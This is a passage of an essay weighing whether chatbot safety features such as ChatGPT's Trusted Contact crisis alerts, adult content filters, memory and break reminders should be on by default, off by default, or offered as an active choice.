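Crisis alerts are a good candidate for being on by default because the harm they address can be fatal and most people never trigger one. Suppose that without alerts, 10 in a million users would die in a year, each losing 40 years of life, and that giving everyone alerts would prevent one of those deaths. The benefit would average about 21 minutes of life per user per year, far more time than the alerts would take from most users.

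OpenAI can't turn on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alerts by itself, because someone has to receive them. An adult who wants the feature has to nominate another adult, who must accept within a week, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (Tarre, 2026). A person in a crisis is unlikely to go through this process.

Active choice suits this setting well because people differ in whom they would trust, know the answer better than OpenAI does, and can easily put off choosing for years. ChatGPT could ask for a contact at sign-up and accept "nobody" as an answer. The heise online article *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that a trained team reviews each case, the message contains no transcript, and the user can remove the contact at any time, so the loss of privacy is fairly small.

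Teenagers could get the same question about a parent, but those whose parents are part of the problem would be safer if they could name a different adult.

### Content filters for adults

For adults, leaving a filter off by default is easier to defend. Adults usually know what upsets them, and a filter that hides things they want to see is a daily nuisance. In Ofcom's trial, only 24% of adults chose the filter when the screen preselected nothing, so by Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's rule it should be off by default. Asking at sign-up would be even better if the question is short, because the 24% who want the filter would not have to look for the setting.

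The rule gives no clear answer for teenagers, since 51% of those in a similar trial chose the filter. The arguments for turning the filter on for them are that they are less able to judge the risk and that their parents want it on.

### Memory

Memory doesn't fit the worked example, because nobody knows whether it is safer on or off. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Consumer Reports that saved memories can give a user a false sense of intimacy with a chatbot. They may also help the chatbot notice distress that builds up over several conversations. His organisation advised parents to leave memory on, while Engadget recommended turning it off.

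Turning memory off for everyone could therefore increase some harms while reducing others. Asking users once at sign-up wouldn't help much either, because they haven't yet seen what the chatbot remembers or how it uses that information. Asking when the chatbot is about to save something sensitive, such as a diagnosis, would be more useful. The user would then know what she was deciding, and the chatbot could still save routine details, such as that she is vegetarian, without asking.

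### Break reminders

An opt-in break reminder probably has almost no effect. Few people turn it on, and someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot late into the night has little reason to ask for interruptions. Turning it on for everyone reaches those people but also interrupts many who are using the chatbot well. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done.

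A company can avoid most of that burden by choosing when the reminder appears. If it appears only after two hours of use in a day, counted across all chats, people who use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day never see it. In the worked example, a reminder shown only to the 20,000 high-risk users would prevent 500 harms without anyone having to turn it on, and the other 980,000 users would not be bothered. Long use is an imperfect sign of risk, since a student revising for an exam may also spend three hours with ChatGPT. The figure of 500 is also based on the assumption that the reminder prevents a tenth of harms, which nobody appears to have shown for a chatbot.
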